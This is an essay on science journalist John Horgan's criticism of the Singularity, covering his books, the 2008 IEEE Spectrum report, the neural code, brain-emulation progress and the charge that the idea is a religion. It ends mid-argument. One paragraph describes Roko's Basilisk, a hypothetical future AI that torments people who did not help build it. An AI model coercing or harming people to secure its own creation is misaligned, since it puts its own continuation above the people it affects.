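# John Horgan's criticism of the Singularity and of AI hype

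## Who is John Horgan, and what is he arguing against?

John Horgan, born in 1953, is an American science journalist whose best-known book, *The End of Science* (1996), argued that the great age of scientific discovery is probably over. He is also a long-standing critic of the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Many versions also predict that people will merge with the machines. Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the Singularity, wrote on the 2010 episode page *John Horgan On The End Of Science* that Horgan was perhaps the best-known critic of the idea and of its chief popularizer, the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

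Horgan got his first writing job in 1983 at IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He stayed until 1986 and, according to Mind Matters, shared the optimism about AI that was common then. From 1986 to 1997 he was a staff writer at Scientific American, which, he writes on his website, fired him in a dispute over his book *The End of Science*. Since 2005 he has taught at Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey. He wrote Cross-Check as a Scientific American blog from 2010 until the magazine retired its blogs in 2020, then wrote opinion pieces there until 2022. In 2023 he reused the name for his own free online journal. A cross-check is a hockey foul in which a player hits an opponent with the stick, and Horgan says it describes how he treats experts with "flimsily supported big ideas". According to Scientific American's summary of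 one column, he took on string theory, multiverses, meditation and the Singularity.

Horgan's degrees are in English and journalism, and he works mostly by interviewing specialists. His claims about the brain, in particular, rest on the authority of the neuroscientists he quotes.

### The End of Science and The Undiscovered Mind

The thesis of *The End of Science* is narrower than the title. Horgan (1997) restated it in *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, written for the website Edge after a year of complaints. It concerns pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it, and he thinks applied science has much further to go. Horgan believes that scientists' current map of reality, from quarks to galaxies, and their history of it, from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*, are essentially true. He therefore expects researchers to refine and apply them, but thinks they are unlikely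 to find anything else as deep as evolution by natural selection or quantum mechanics. He lists social, economic, physical and cognitive limits on research, but considers science's past success the biggest obstacle.

The argument depends heavily on the word "fundamental", which Horgan admitted he had failed to define in the book. He later defined a theory as fundamental in proportion to how widely it applies in space and time. Quantum mechanics qualifies because it applies everywhere, as far as anyone knows. The double helix is a detail by comparison, since it showed how heredity works at the molecular level but forced no serious revision of Darwin's theory. Horgan says scientists who want more than details end up doing "ironic science", speculation that never converges on the truth. His favorite example is superstring theory, whose strings are so small that physicists would need an accelerator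 1,000 light years around to probe them directly.

Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics who coined the word "Horganism" for excessive pessimism about science, objected in *Physics Today* in 1999 that whenever a question is answered, science moves on to a new kind of question, and that the supply looks endless. Horgan had already agreed in the Edge essay that answers raise new questions, but he argued that the answerable ones tend to concern details, such as when our ancestors first walked upright, while no possible evidence could answer the profound ones, such as why the big bang happened at all.

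That reply works only if no question is both profound and answerable. But Horgan names a possible exception in the same essay, where he calls the human mind "by far the most wide open frontier for science".

*The Undiscovered Mind* (1999) is his attempt to close that gap. The subtitle, *How the Human Brain Defies Replication, Medication and Explanation*, roughly summarizes the argument, which Horgan applies to neuroscience, psychoanalysis, psychiatric drugs, evolutionary psychology, behavioral genetics and artificial intelligence. The Edge essay contains an early version. He expects that neuroscientists will match brain processes to mental functions in ever finer detail, with real medical benefits, but still not arrive at a unified theory of the mind. As evidence, he argues that Freud's psychoanalysis persists because no rival theory or treatment has proved significantly better. His reading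 of the literature is that Prozac works no better than older antidepressants, which work no better than talking to a therapist.

Horgan's later case against the Singularity draws on both books. His suspicion of extrapolated progress comes from *The End of Science*. He says people born into an era of exponential growth take it for a permanent feature of reality, when it may be a fluke of a few centuries. *The Undiscovered Mind* adds the more specific idea that engineers will struggle to copy or surpass something nobody can explain.

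Only the second of these bears directly on AI. A thinking machine would be a feat of engineering, so an end to deep discoveries in pure science would not rule one out. Horgan made the same distinction in 1997 when he discussed computer models, saying that in engineering a model either works or it doesn't, and "truth" is irrelevant. He added that the limits of applied science were coming into view, and cited fusion power, cancer and the quest for immortality. But he conceded that Dolly, the sheep cloned from an adult cell, had surprised many scientists who thought such cloning impossible.

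Horgan has wavered on the larger thesis of *The End of Science* but has not given it up. In *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023), he admitted that learning quantum mechanics with the mathematics was making him doubt it. When Sheffield asked him in *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026) whether he would retract it after thirty years, Horgan said no, he thought he had been onto something. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has disagreements with the book, suggested in Backreaction's *Book review* (2018) that people resent him because his gloomy prediction turned out right.

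### What the word "Singularity" covers

People use the term "Singularity" for at least three claims. One is that machines will design ever better machines, rapidly leaving human intelligence behind. Another is that people will merge with their technology. The boldest is that mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind from the brain into a computer, will let people live indefinitely. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, machines could improve themselves without anyone being uploaded, and brain implants could become common without runaway growth in intelligence.

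The claim about self-improving machines is the oldest of the three in this literature. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". This requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to keep the chain going, an assumption Good did not argue for. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, rejected it in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), saying that intelligence depends largely on training and experience, and that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but without runaway self-improvement.

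Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the Singularity its current name. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined it as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and considered greater-than-human intelligence its essential feature. He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces that merge people with machines so closely that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought human extinction was possible. He also doubted that an immortal mind would stay the same person, because a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that did grow would stop feeling kinship with its earlier self.

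Vinge also saw that his forecast conflicted with the one Horgan would make famous three years later. If computer hardware stalled, he wrote, the world might get a golden age and an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Stent had named superhuman intelligence as a development that would be enough to break his projections. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks, would also break part of Horgan's thesis, because it would remove the cognitive limits on science. Physical limits would presumably remain, such as the lack of a particle accelerator 1,000 light-years long.

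Kurzweil combined all three claims. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology. He promised that "our mortality will be in our own hands," but added that living as long as we want is subtly different from living forever. He uses "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought through what it means for their own life. Horgan uses the word more loosely, for anyone who expects the Singularity within decades.

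Kurzweil bases his confidence on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each advance in a technology speeds up the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would multiply it by 1,024 over a century. Adding up the progress made over this century gives between 10,000 and 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, depending on how one counts the steps. Kurzweil says about 20,000. The arithmetic is fine, but there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress". His claims about computing are much better supported. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation.

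Kurzweil and Horgan disagree directly on this point. Kurzweil holds that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process, including technology, and accuses experts of "scientist's pessimism", a habit of judging the future by the difficulty of their current work. He recalls that in 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. The example is a fair criticism of cautious experts, but it is weaker evidence about minds, because the genome project had a known goal and a method that mainly needed to get faster.

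Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first to link computer hardware to human intelligence numerically. In 1988 he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the rate at which computers were improving, and projected that hardware for roughly human-level performance would exist by 2010. He also took uploading seriously, and described in his book *Mind Children* how a mind might move from a brain into a machine.

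The dates these men set are for different events.

| Who | Predicted event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
| Moravec | Hardware able to support human-level performance | 2010 |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | Not before 2005 or after 2030, or he would "be surprised" |
| Kurzweil | A machine that passes for human in conversation by text (the Turing test) | 2029 |
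| Kurzweil | The Singularity, with human minds extended millions of times by AI | Around 2045 |

Good's date passed without such a machine. Vinge repeated his in 2008, barring catastrophes, and Kurzweil kept both of his in 2024.

### The June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum

Horgan's first major article on the Singularity appeared in a June 2008 special report in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine where he had started out. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, explained why the magazine had published the report. The Singularity had acquired best-selling books, an annual conference at Stanford and a forthcoming film, and he thought science journalists were covering it with undue respect. "This has all gone on too long," he wrote. Zorpette said that most of the contributors had no record of embracing or rejecting the Singularity. He himself rejected Kurzweil's claim that some people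 now alive will live indefinitely, writing that "we all know it's wrong".

Horgan's objection, however, was to immortality, and he acknowledged that some versions of the Singularity don't involve it. He expected computers to become "ridiculously powerful" and thought a machine would eventually be conscious.

The contributors were more varied than the introduction suggests. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) concluded in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* that machines eventually can be. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, agreed that people are machines and that engineers should in principle be able to build their equal, but he expected change to be gradual, probably with no true artificial intelligence before 2030. The economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen to workers if machines of merely human intellect became cheap. Sally Adee reported on a project to map the brain in enough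 detail to re-create it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold and the nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones wrote the skeptical pieces. Nordmann attacked the extrapolations. As Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) summarizes it, Jones argued that tiny robots able to repair every bodily flaw would violate the laws of physics. Vinge wrote the final piece.

Short comments from well-known technologists and scientists leaned toward doubt. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Gordon Moore, whose observation about the growth of computer chips Kurzweil and others rely on, called himself a skeptic but admitted he did not know why. Douglas Hofstadter, who models mental processes on computers, thought it might happen someday but doubted it would in the next couple of centuries. The magazine also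 printed a chart by Paul Wallich that sorted people into believers and doubters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom protested that it labeled him a true believer who expected the Singularity within thirty years, although it correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

Horgan had the lead article in IEEE's coverage of the Singularity, according to the Thinking as Hobby blog post *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008). *The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008) argues that singularitarians vastly underestimate the brain, whose code nobody has cracked, and ends by calling their vision religious rather than scientific. Horgan wrote that most versions of the Singularity involve "bionic brain boosting", in which people first become cyborgs with chips in their heads, then abandon their bodies and upload themselves into cyberspace.

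This describes Kurzweil and Moravec reasonably well but fits Vinge badly. Horgan writes of a merger with machines that will end in immortal, software-based humans, then reports that "it" will happen no later than 2030, according to Vinge. But Vinge's 2030 was a date for greater-than-human intelligence by any route, and he set no date for uploading. The slip matters because most of Horgan's evidence in the article concerns how hard it would be to read, copy or rewire a living brain. That evidence counts heavily against uploading and a good deal against merging, but it counts against Good's chain of machines designing better machines only if their builders must first understand the brain.

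### Horgan's main writings on the subject

- 1996: *The End of Science*, which includes a chapter on "machine science".
- 1997: "Why I Think Science Is Ending", his summary of the book and replies to ten objections.
- 1999: *The Undiscovered Mind*.
- June 2008: "The Consciousness Conundrum", in IEEE Spectrum.
- 2016: "The Singularity and the Neural Code" and an interview with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both in Cross-Check at Scientific American.
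- 2020: "Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?", in Scientific American.
- October 2023: "Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype", in the new Cross-Check, as are all the later pieces.
- October 2025: "The Singularity Cult" and "Will AI Save Us From AI?"
- February 2026: "What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?"
- March 2026: "I Hate AI!"

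## Must science understand the brain before minds can be copied or surpassed?

*The Consciousness Conundrum* rests on the claim that neuroscientists don't know how a brain makes a mind. Horgan repeated this claim eight years later in *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, for Scientific American. He quotes Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on memory in sea slugs: "No one has the foggiest notion." Another laureate, Gerald Edelman, told him that a brain never responds to the same input with the same set of signals twice.

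On the *Scientific American* podcast *One Singular Sensation* (2008), Horgan said that there is nothing mystical about the brain, which is "just fantastically complicated". In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (2008), he wrote that he had tentatively given up his belief that nobody would ever solve that problem. So in 2008, at least, he disagreed with Kurzweil mostly about how long it would take.

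### The ten-petaflop sum

Singularitarians often compare brains with computers by counting operations. Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with action potentials, also called spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Spikes affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. Horgan gives the usual sum, which assumes a quadrillion synapses and an average of 10 spikes a second at each:

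10¹⁵ synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

That is 10 quadrillion operations per second, or 10 petaflops. In 2008, IBM's Blue Gene/P could in theory reach 3 quadrillion with 884,736 processors, though no customer had ordered one that large. Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass 10 quadrillion within a decade if trends continued, and by 2016 some had.

Horgan rejects the calculation's assumptions that one spike at one synapse equals one computer operation and that nothing else in the brain computes. Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University in England, suspects that genetic and hormonal processes also handle information, which could make the brain's capacity many orders of magnitude larger. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Koch and Tononi put it at a couple of hundred trillion, which would reduce the estimate to about 2 petaflops.

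Underestimating the brain's capacity wouldn't delay computers much in matching it, though, if computing power grows exponentially. If the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, computers need only ten more doublings. Software matters more here than estimates of capacity, and faster computers don't provide it.

The record since then supports Horgan on this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes simulations of simplified neurons that run on large clusters of graphics chips and approach the scale of a human brain. These simulations are feasibility tests and produce nothing like a human mind.

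Memory is a tighter hardware limit than operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 0.1 petaflops, which a single advanced chip can deliver, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while that chip holds only 0.288 terabytes.

### The candidate codes

Horgan calls the missing software the neural code, the unknown rules by which brain activity becomes perceptions, memories, meanings and intentions. He thinks researchers have plenty of candidates, all seriously flawed.

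The oldest candidate for the neural code is the rate code. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and showed that they fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger, up to about 200 spikes a second. Horgan considers this a crude way to send information, like humming at different pitches. A temporal code also uses the timing of the spikes. Suppose a short period is divided into six slots, with 1 for a spike and 0 for none. The sequences 010101 and 100011 each contain three spikes, so a rate code treats them as the same message, but a temporal code distinguishes them. Six slots allow seven messages in a rate code (zero to six spikes) and 2⁶, or 64, in a temporal code.

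Horgan reports that some neuroscientists expect temporal codes to dominate in brain areas involved in decision-making, where neurons fire only once or twice a second. The blogger at Thinking as a Hobby found this a bit misleading, because timing also matters in much simpler tasks that scientists understand well. For example, a barn owl locates a sound partly because neurons serving the nearer ear fire slightly earlier.

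Other candidates, known as population codes, involve many neurons at once. In Edelman's neural Darwinism, groups of neurons representing different memories, such as a dog, a cat or a weasel, compete, and the brain settles on the group that best matches what it is seeing. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that neurons firing in step 40 times a second play a key role in consciousness. Wolf Singer, a German neuroscientist who also favors such synchronous oscillations, told Horgan that the brain probably uses many other codes as well.

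Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and found single neurons that respond to images of a specific person, such as Bill Clinton or Sylvester Stallone. Horgan takes this as a sign that one neuron may have enormous computing power, which is another reason to distrust the ten-petaflop estimate.

Koch doubts that there is a universal code. Codes seem to vary between species and between the senses of one animal, since the sounds in a word change within a fraction of a second while smells come and go slowly. Horgan uses this to show how hard the problem is. But it also undermines his suggestion that cracking "the" code could bring "unlimited power over our brains", because researchers can work out many local codes one at a time and get something useful from each.

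By 2008, Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh had shown that monkeys can learn to control robotic arms through chips in the motor cortex, according to IEEE Spectrum. Implants have since let some paralyzed people speak through a computer. The decoders in these systems are trained on one person's signals for one task, and they work best for movement, including the movements of speech. But Schwartz said that nobody knew how the brain encodes memories, which an upload would have to preserve.

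Getting signals out of the brain is a separate problem. Surgeons have to drill through the skull to place electrodes, which risks infection and brain damage. Singularitarians conceded that no existing interface was good enough for uploading. They predicted that uploading would instead rely on a technology that does not exist, in which microscopic robots called nanobots, linked by something like Wi-Fi, would record and adjust every neuron from inside the brain.

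### Rose's cerebroscope

Rose thinks that even perfect recordings would not be enough. He imagines a "cerebroscope" that captures everything happening in a brain, at every scale, in real time. It records his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose says a scientist could not work out from the recording what he feels, because his response depends on his whole past, including a day in childhood when a bus almost ran him over. The scientist would need his "entire neural and hormonal life history", the experiences that went with it, and knowledge of the society around him. Rose's attitude to buses would change, for example, if terrorists had just attacked one.

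Horgan concludes that each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable", and certainly not simple enough to extract from a brain and move to another medium.

This doesn't follow, because the thought experiment is about interpreting a brain, while uploading requires copying one. If the near miss with the bus still affects how Rose reacts, it must have left some physical trace in him. A sufficiently complete copy would include that trace even if nobody knew what it meant, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. John Messerly's response, in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, was more cautious than Horgan's conclusion. He took the uniqueness of each psyche to suggest that transferring one would be exceedingly difficult.

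The cerebroscope is a better argument against mind reading than against uploading. Rose's point about genes and hormones is a stronger objection to uploading, because it leaves open how much of the brain, and perhaps of the body, a copy would have to include. Horgan made a related point on the podcast when he said that the mind might be software that can run only in the tissue where it evolved. This is unproven, although nobody has run a mind on anything else.

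### Brain mapping and emulation in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it wasn't there.

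An emulation needs recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome) and a working model that combines them. Their survey shows how far each has got:

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 50% | Complete, about ten datasets | Reproduce some basic behaviors |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands | Complete in adults of both sexes | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
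| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Mouse | About 1 million, or 1% | 1 cubic millimeter, about 120,000 neurons | Detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | Tiny areas, in patients | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain | Feasibility tests |

Nobody has built anything close to a cerebroscope, even for a worm. No method records every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The largest recordings use calcium imaging, which films neurons as they light up with activity, typically at 1 to 30 frames a second. That is too slow to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron, so the recordings often can't distinguish spike patterns such as 010101 and 100011.

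Wiring maps have advanced much faster. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. In the human sample, researchers have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

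The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping the 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a software replica of a fly brain inside a simulated body. The only detailed account cited here is an investor's blog post, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The replica has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The simulated fly walks, turns, and grooms its antennae.

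Eon got recognizable behavior mostly from a wiring diagram, without a general theory of how flies think, which is some evidence against Horgan. But the model has no rules for changing its connections, so the simulated fly can't form memories, and a human upload with the same defect couldn't learn anything new.

Zanichelli and colleagues also consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Much as Rose did, they list hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that modulate neurons as possibilities. No one can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its structure alone. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, which may partly explain the slow progress.

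According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford scientists plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful. Even if the model predicts brain activity well, it will be an emulation only if its inner workings also match the brain's.

### Fifty million bytes and thirty doublings

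In his 2010 Scientific American column *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan quotes Kurzweil as saying that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes.

The ratio is reasonable as arithmetic. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of the neuron each of a quadrillion synapses leads to would take up about 4.6 quadrillion bytes, around 90 million times the size of Kurzweil's compressed genome.

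But this also means the genome can't contain the list. It guides the growth of a brain, and chance and experience determine much of the detail. The inherited part of the design may therefore be fairly compact, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a learning machine from scratch. It doesn't help with uploading, because an upload has to keep a person's memories, and even identical twins, who have nearly the same genome, have different memories.

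Horgan replied, without disputing the byte count, that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. He cited a New York Times report that the first draft of the human genome had produced little of the promised medical benefit after ten years. This is a fair answer to Kurzweil's claim that the genome's complexity is "a level of complexity we can handle", because even a short genome can be very hard to understand.

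Defending Kurzweil in 2010, Aaron Saenz replied that exponential progress looks negligible until late. Thirty doublings turn one into about a billion, but after 23 the total is still below 1% of that. On this view, Horgan was judging progress too early.

The human wiring map covers only 0.00007% of a brain, but about 20 doublings would take it to a whole brain, so the reply deserves attention. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years. But going from a million neurons to 100 billion takes about 17 doublings, which at that rate would take more than forty years, well past Kurzweil's 2045. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect physical limits to make whole-brain recording in living mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Mapping dead tissue doesn't face the same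 limits, so Saenz's argument is stronger there.

It also assumes that the quantity that keeps doubling is the one that matters. Biologists finished sequencing the human genome, but Horgan complained that understanding and cures had not followed. The roundworm supports his point even better. Scientists published the wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986, and forty years later their models still reproduce only some of its behavior.

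### Building a mind without copying a brain

The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi had already cited the worm as a warning in 2008. It has just 302 neurons, but more than two decades after they were mapped, there was no working model of how they function. Koch and Tononi therefore agreed with Horgan that copying the human brain was not a promising route for the next few decades. They still expected conscious machines eventually, and suggested starting with a simplified, mammal-like design and evolving it.

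They also proposed a test in which a machine is shown a frame from the film *Repo Man* and should conclude that one man is robbing another in a liquor store. To pass, it would have to do as well as a person on any scene. They wrote that no program came close, but that layered networks of "neuronlike elements" were learning to categorize images about as well as the best vision systems of the day. Those networks borrowed a rough layout from the brain but did not copy its neural code. AI systems can now describe many such scenes, which may or may not mean they are conscious.

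Vinge's essay in the same issue conceded that if people are badly wrong about the nature of thought, that could be a showstopper. But he thought the research that might lead to a Singularity was much broader than formal computation, and he added a fifth route to his earlier four, a network of embedded microprocessors that becomes superhuman. Most of the five don't require anyone to read out a brain. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes, he imagined researchers trying variations on a general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. His evidence for such speed was thin, consisting of analogies to fast-spreading computer worms and to the rise of humans among the animals.

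Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI but rejects much of Kurzweil's picture. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms from neuroscience, just as the first airplanes did not look like birds. He also doubted that merging people with machines would produce the first superhuman intelligence, comparing it to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse when a car would still be faster.

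The analogy is imperfect, because anyone can see whether an airplane flies, while people disagree about what would count as intelligence. But it does show the gap in Horgan's argument. On the podcast he set consciousness aside and said that even recognizing a can of Coke was "profoundly mysterious". Neuroscientists still lack a full account of how a brain does this, but engineers have used examples to train machines that recognize cans, and they don't fully understand how those machines work either. Brains themselves evolved without anyone understanding how they work.

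Even so, building AI and copying brains overlap, because AI already helps with the neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues credit it with much of the fall in the cost of mapping the brain's wiring, and the latest methods have cut key tracing errors at least tenfold. A far more capable AI might also speed up the search for the neural code, but it would still need recordings that no instrument can yet make.

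## Is the Singularity a religion, and would that make it false?

Horgan called the Singularity a religious vision at the end of his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, borrowing the nickname "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. In some Christian accounts of the end times, the rapture is when Jesus carries the faithful off to heaven.

The charge combines four claims, and Horgan has stressed different ones in different pieces:

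- The Singularity resembles a religious doctrine, with salvation and an afterlife.
- People believe in it because they want to escape death.
- The fact that clever, successful people believe in it is no evidence for it.
- It draws talent away from problems such as war, poverty and climate change.

### Heaven, hell and cults

Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is easy to compare to a religion. In *Science Cult* (2009), an essay for Newsweek, Horgan wrote that singularitarians expect to become "immortal, God-like cyberbeings" within decades, and he called the movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". The science writer Carl Zimmer called the essay devastating in Scientific American. In "Singularity Schtick", his 2010 column for Scientific American, Horgan cited a New York Times report that Kurzweil meant to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect the dead, including his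 father. Horgan was still using the word "cult" in October 2025, when his index page, *About Cross-Check*, lists a column called "The Singularity Cult".

Other writers have drawn further parallels with religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres compares the Singularity to the rapture, visions of an AI apocalypse to the final judgment, and the freezing of bodies for later revival to resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, says in the same article that this belief system has more influence than most of the world's religions. It also has a counterpart to hell in Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment described in the MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. In it, a future AI torments anyone who heard of it and did not help to build it, in order to hasten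 its own creation. The idea caused a stir on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded.

The resemblance is real but proves little. A forecast of nuclear war also resembles a biblical apocalypse, and the missiles exist all the same.

"Cult" is a more serious accusation, because the word usually implies a leader whom followers obey and cannot easily leave. Horgan doesn't define it. His evidence in 2010 is mostly commercial and describes a business with devoted customers: Kurzweil's books, films and health supplements, and a Singularity University where courses cost as much as $25,000. Some people inside the movement partly agreed with him. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter conceded that "quite a few Singularity believers are cult material". Another was more bothered by people who called the Singularity their retirement plan and used it as an excuse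 for underachieving.

Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, separates the forecast from people's attitude to it. He thinks the Singularity is not in itself a religion, though it is compatible with religious views. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026), an essay from within religious studies, uses the term "secular religion", but as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign of where people are pressing for a better future. Used that way, the label may help explain why the idea attracts followers. But in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one participant tells another, who is writing a book on the subject, that the analogy with religion does not adequately explain what believers are thinking.

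An essay for the Social Science Research Council goes further and concludes that because today's warnings about AI resemble older prophecies, they are "of less concern in the making of policy". This is a bad inference, because policymakers need to know whether the danger exists, and they can't learn that from how old the story is.

### The 2008 debate and the clever believers

Horgan argued his case to believers in the Singularity when he debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, California, on October 25, 2008. Yudkowsky had co-founded the summit's organizer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) advertised keynotes by Kurzweil, who would update his predictions, and Justin Rattner of Intel, who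 thought the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050.

Horgan later called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful". One attendee's report, *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), has some of that fervor. The attendee came away thinking that within a few years a business plan with no section on the Singularity would look incompetent. But he credited the arguments he had heard and expected them to persuade more and more people.

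Kurzweil answered Horgan by name at the next year's summit in New York. According to IEET's *Singularity Summit Coverage*, he said Horgan believed that simulating a brain would take trillions of lines of code, and he replied with his argument from the small size of the genome. He also said that people don't notice how much they already depend on AI, and that if all of it stopped tomorrow, they couldn't get money from a cash machine. The New Atlantis (2009), which had a reporter in the room, agreed with Kurzweil that a critic's incredulity is a weak argument, but complained that he answered common misconceptions instead of the smartest critics. These replies concern whether the technology is feasible and don't address the comparison with religion, though arguably they don't need to.

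Horgan found Kurzweil "all too sincere" in the debate, but by 2010 he wondered whether Kurzweil still believed any of what he said about the Singularity or was "just spouting it" to sell things. The first diagnosis is that Kurzweil fools himself because he is afraid to die, and the second is that he fools his customers. Horgan could move from one to the other while Kurzweil's claims stayed much the same, which shows how little the truth of those claims depends on Kurzweil's motives.

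In the same column, Horgan responded to the New York Times, which he thought had implied that the Singularity deserved respect because of who believed in it. Kurzweil's admirers included Bill Gates and Peter Thiel, and the founders of Google had helped him set up Singularity University. Horgan wrote that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

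He is right about endorsements from people with no special knowledge of the question. A forecaster's record would be better evidence, but Kurzweil's is disputed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he scored his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates are much lower. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) says he at first took Elon Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036" seriously because of Musk's wealth and access to AI laboratories, but then decided it was a religious vision rather than an economic forecast. The prediction does name a year, though, so anyone will be able to check it in 2036.

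The comparison with Catholics works less well for people who build the technology. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction from AI this decade above 10%. Hubinger knows things about current AI systems that outsiders don't, whereas a bishop knows no more about the afterlife than anyone else. But knowing how a model behaves doesn't give anyone a way to calculate the odds of extinction, and Gilman agrees with a critic who thinks the number has no basis. Horgan's own argument about the brain also relies on experts.

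### Can motives settle a forecast?

Horgan finds the "yearning for transcendence" behind the Singularity all too understandable. When he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2016, he said he had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from serious problems, and asked why he was wrong.

"Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky said. "This never works."

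His reason comes from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

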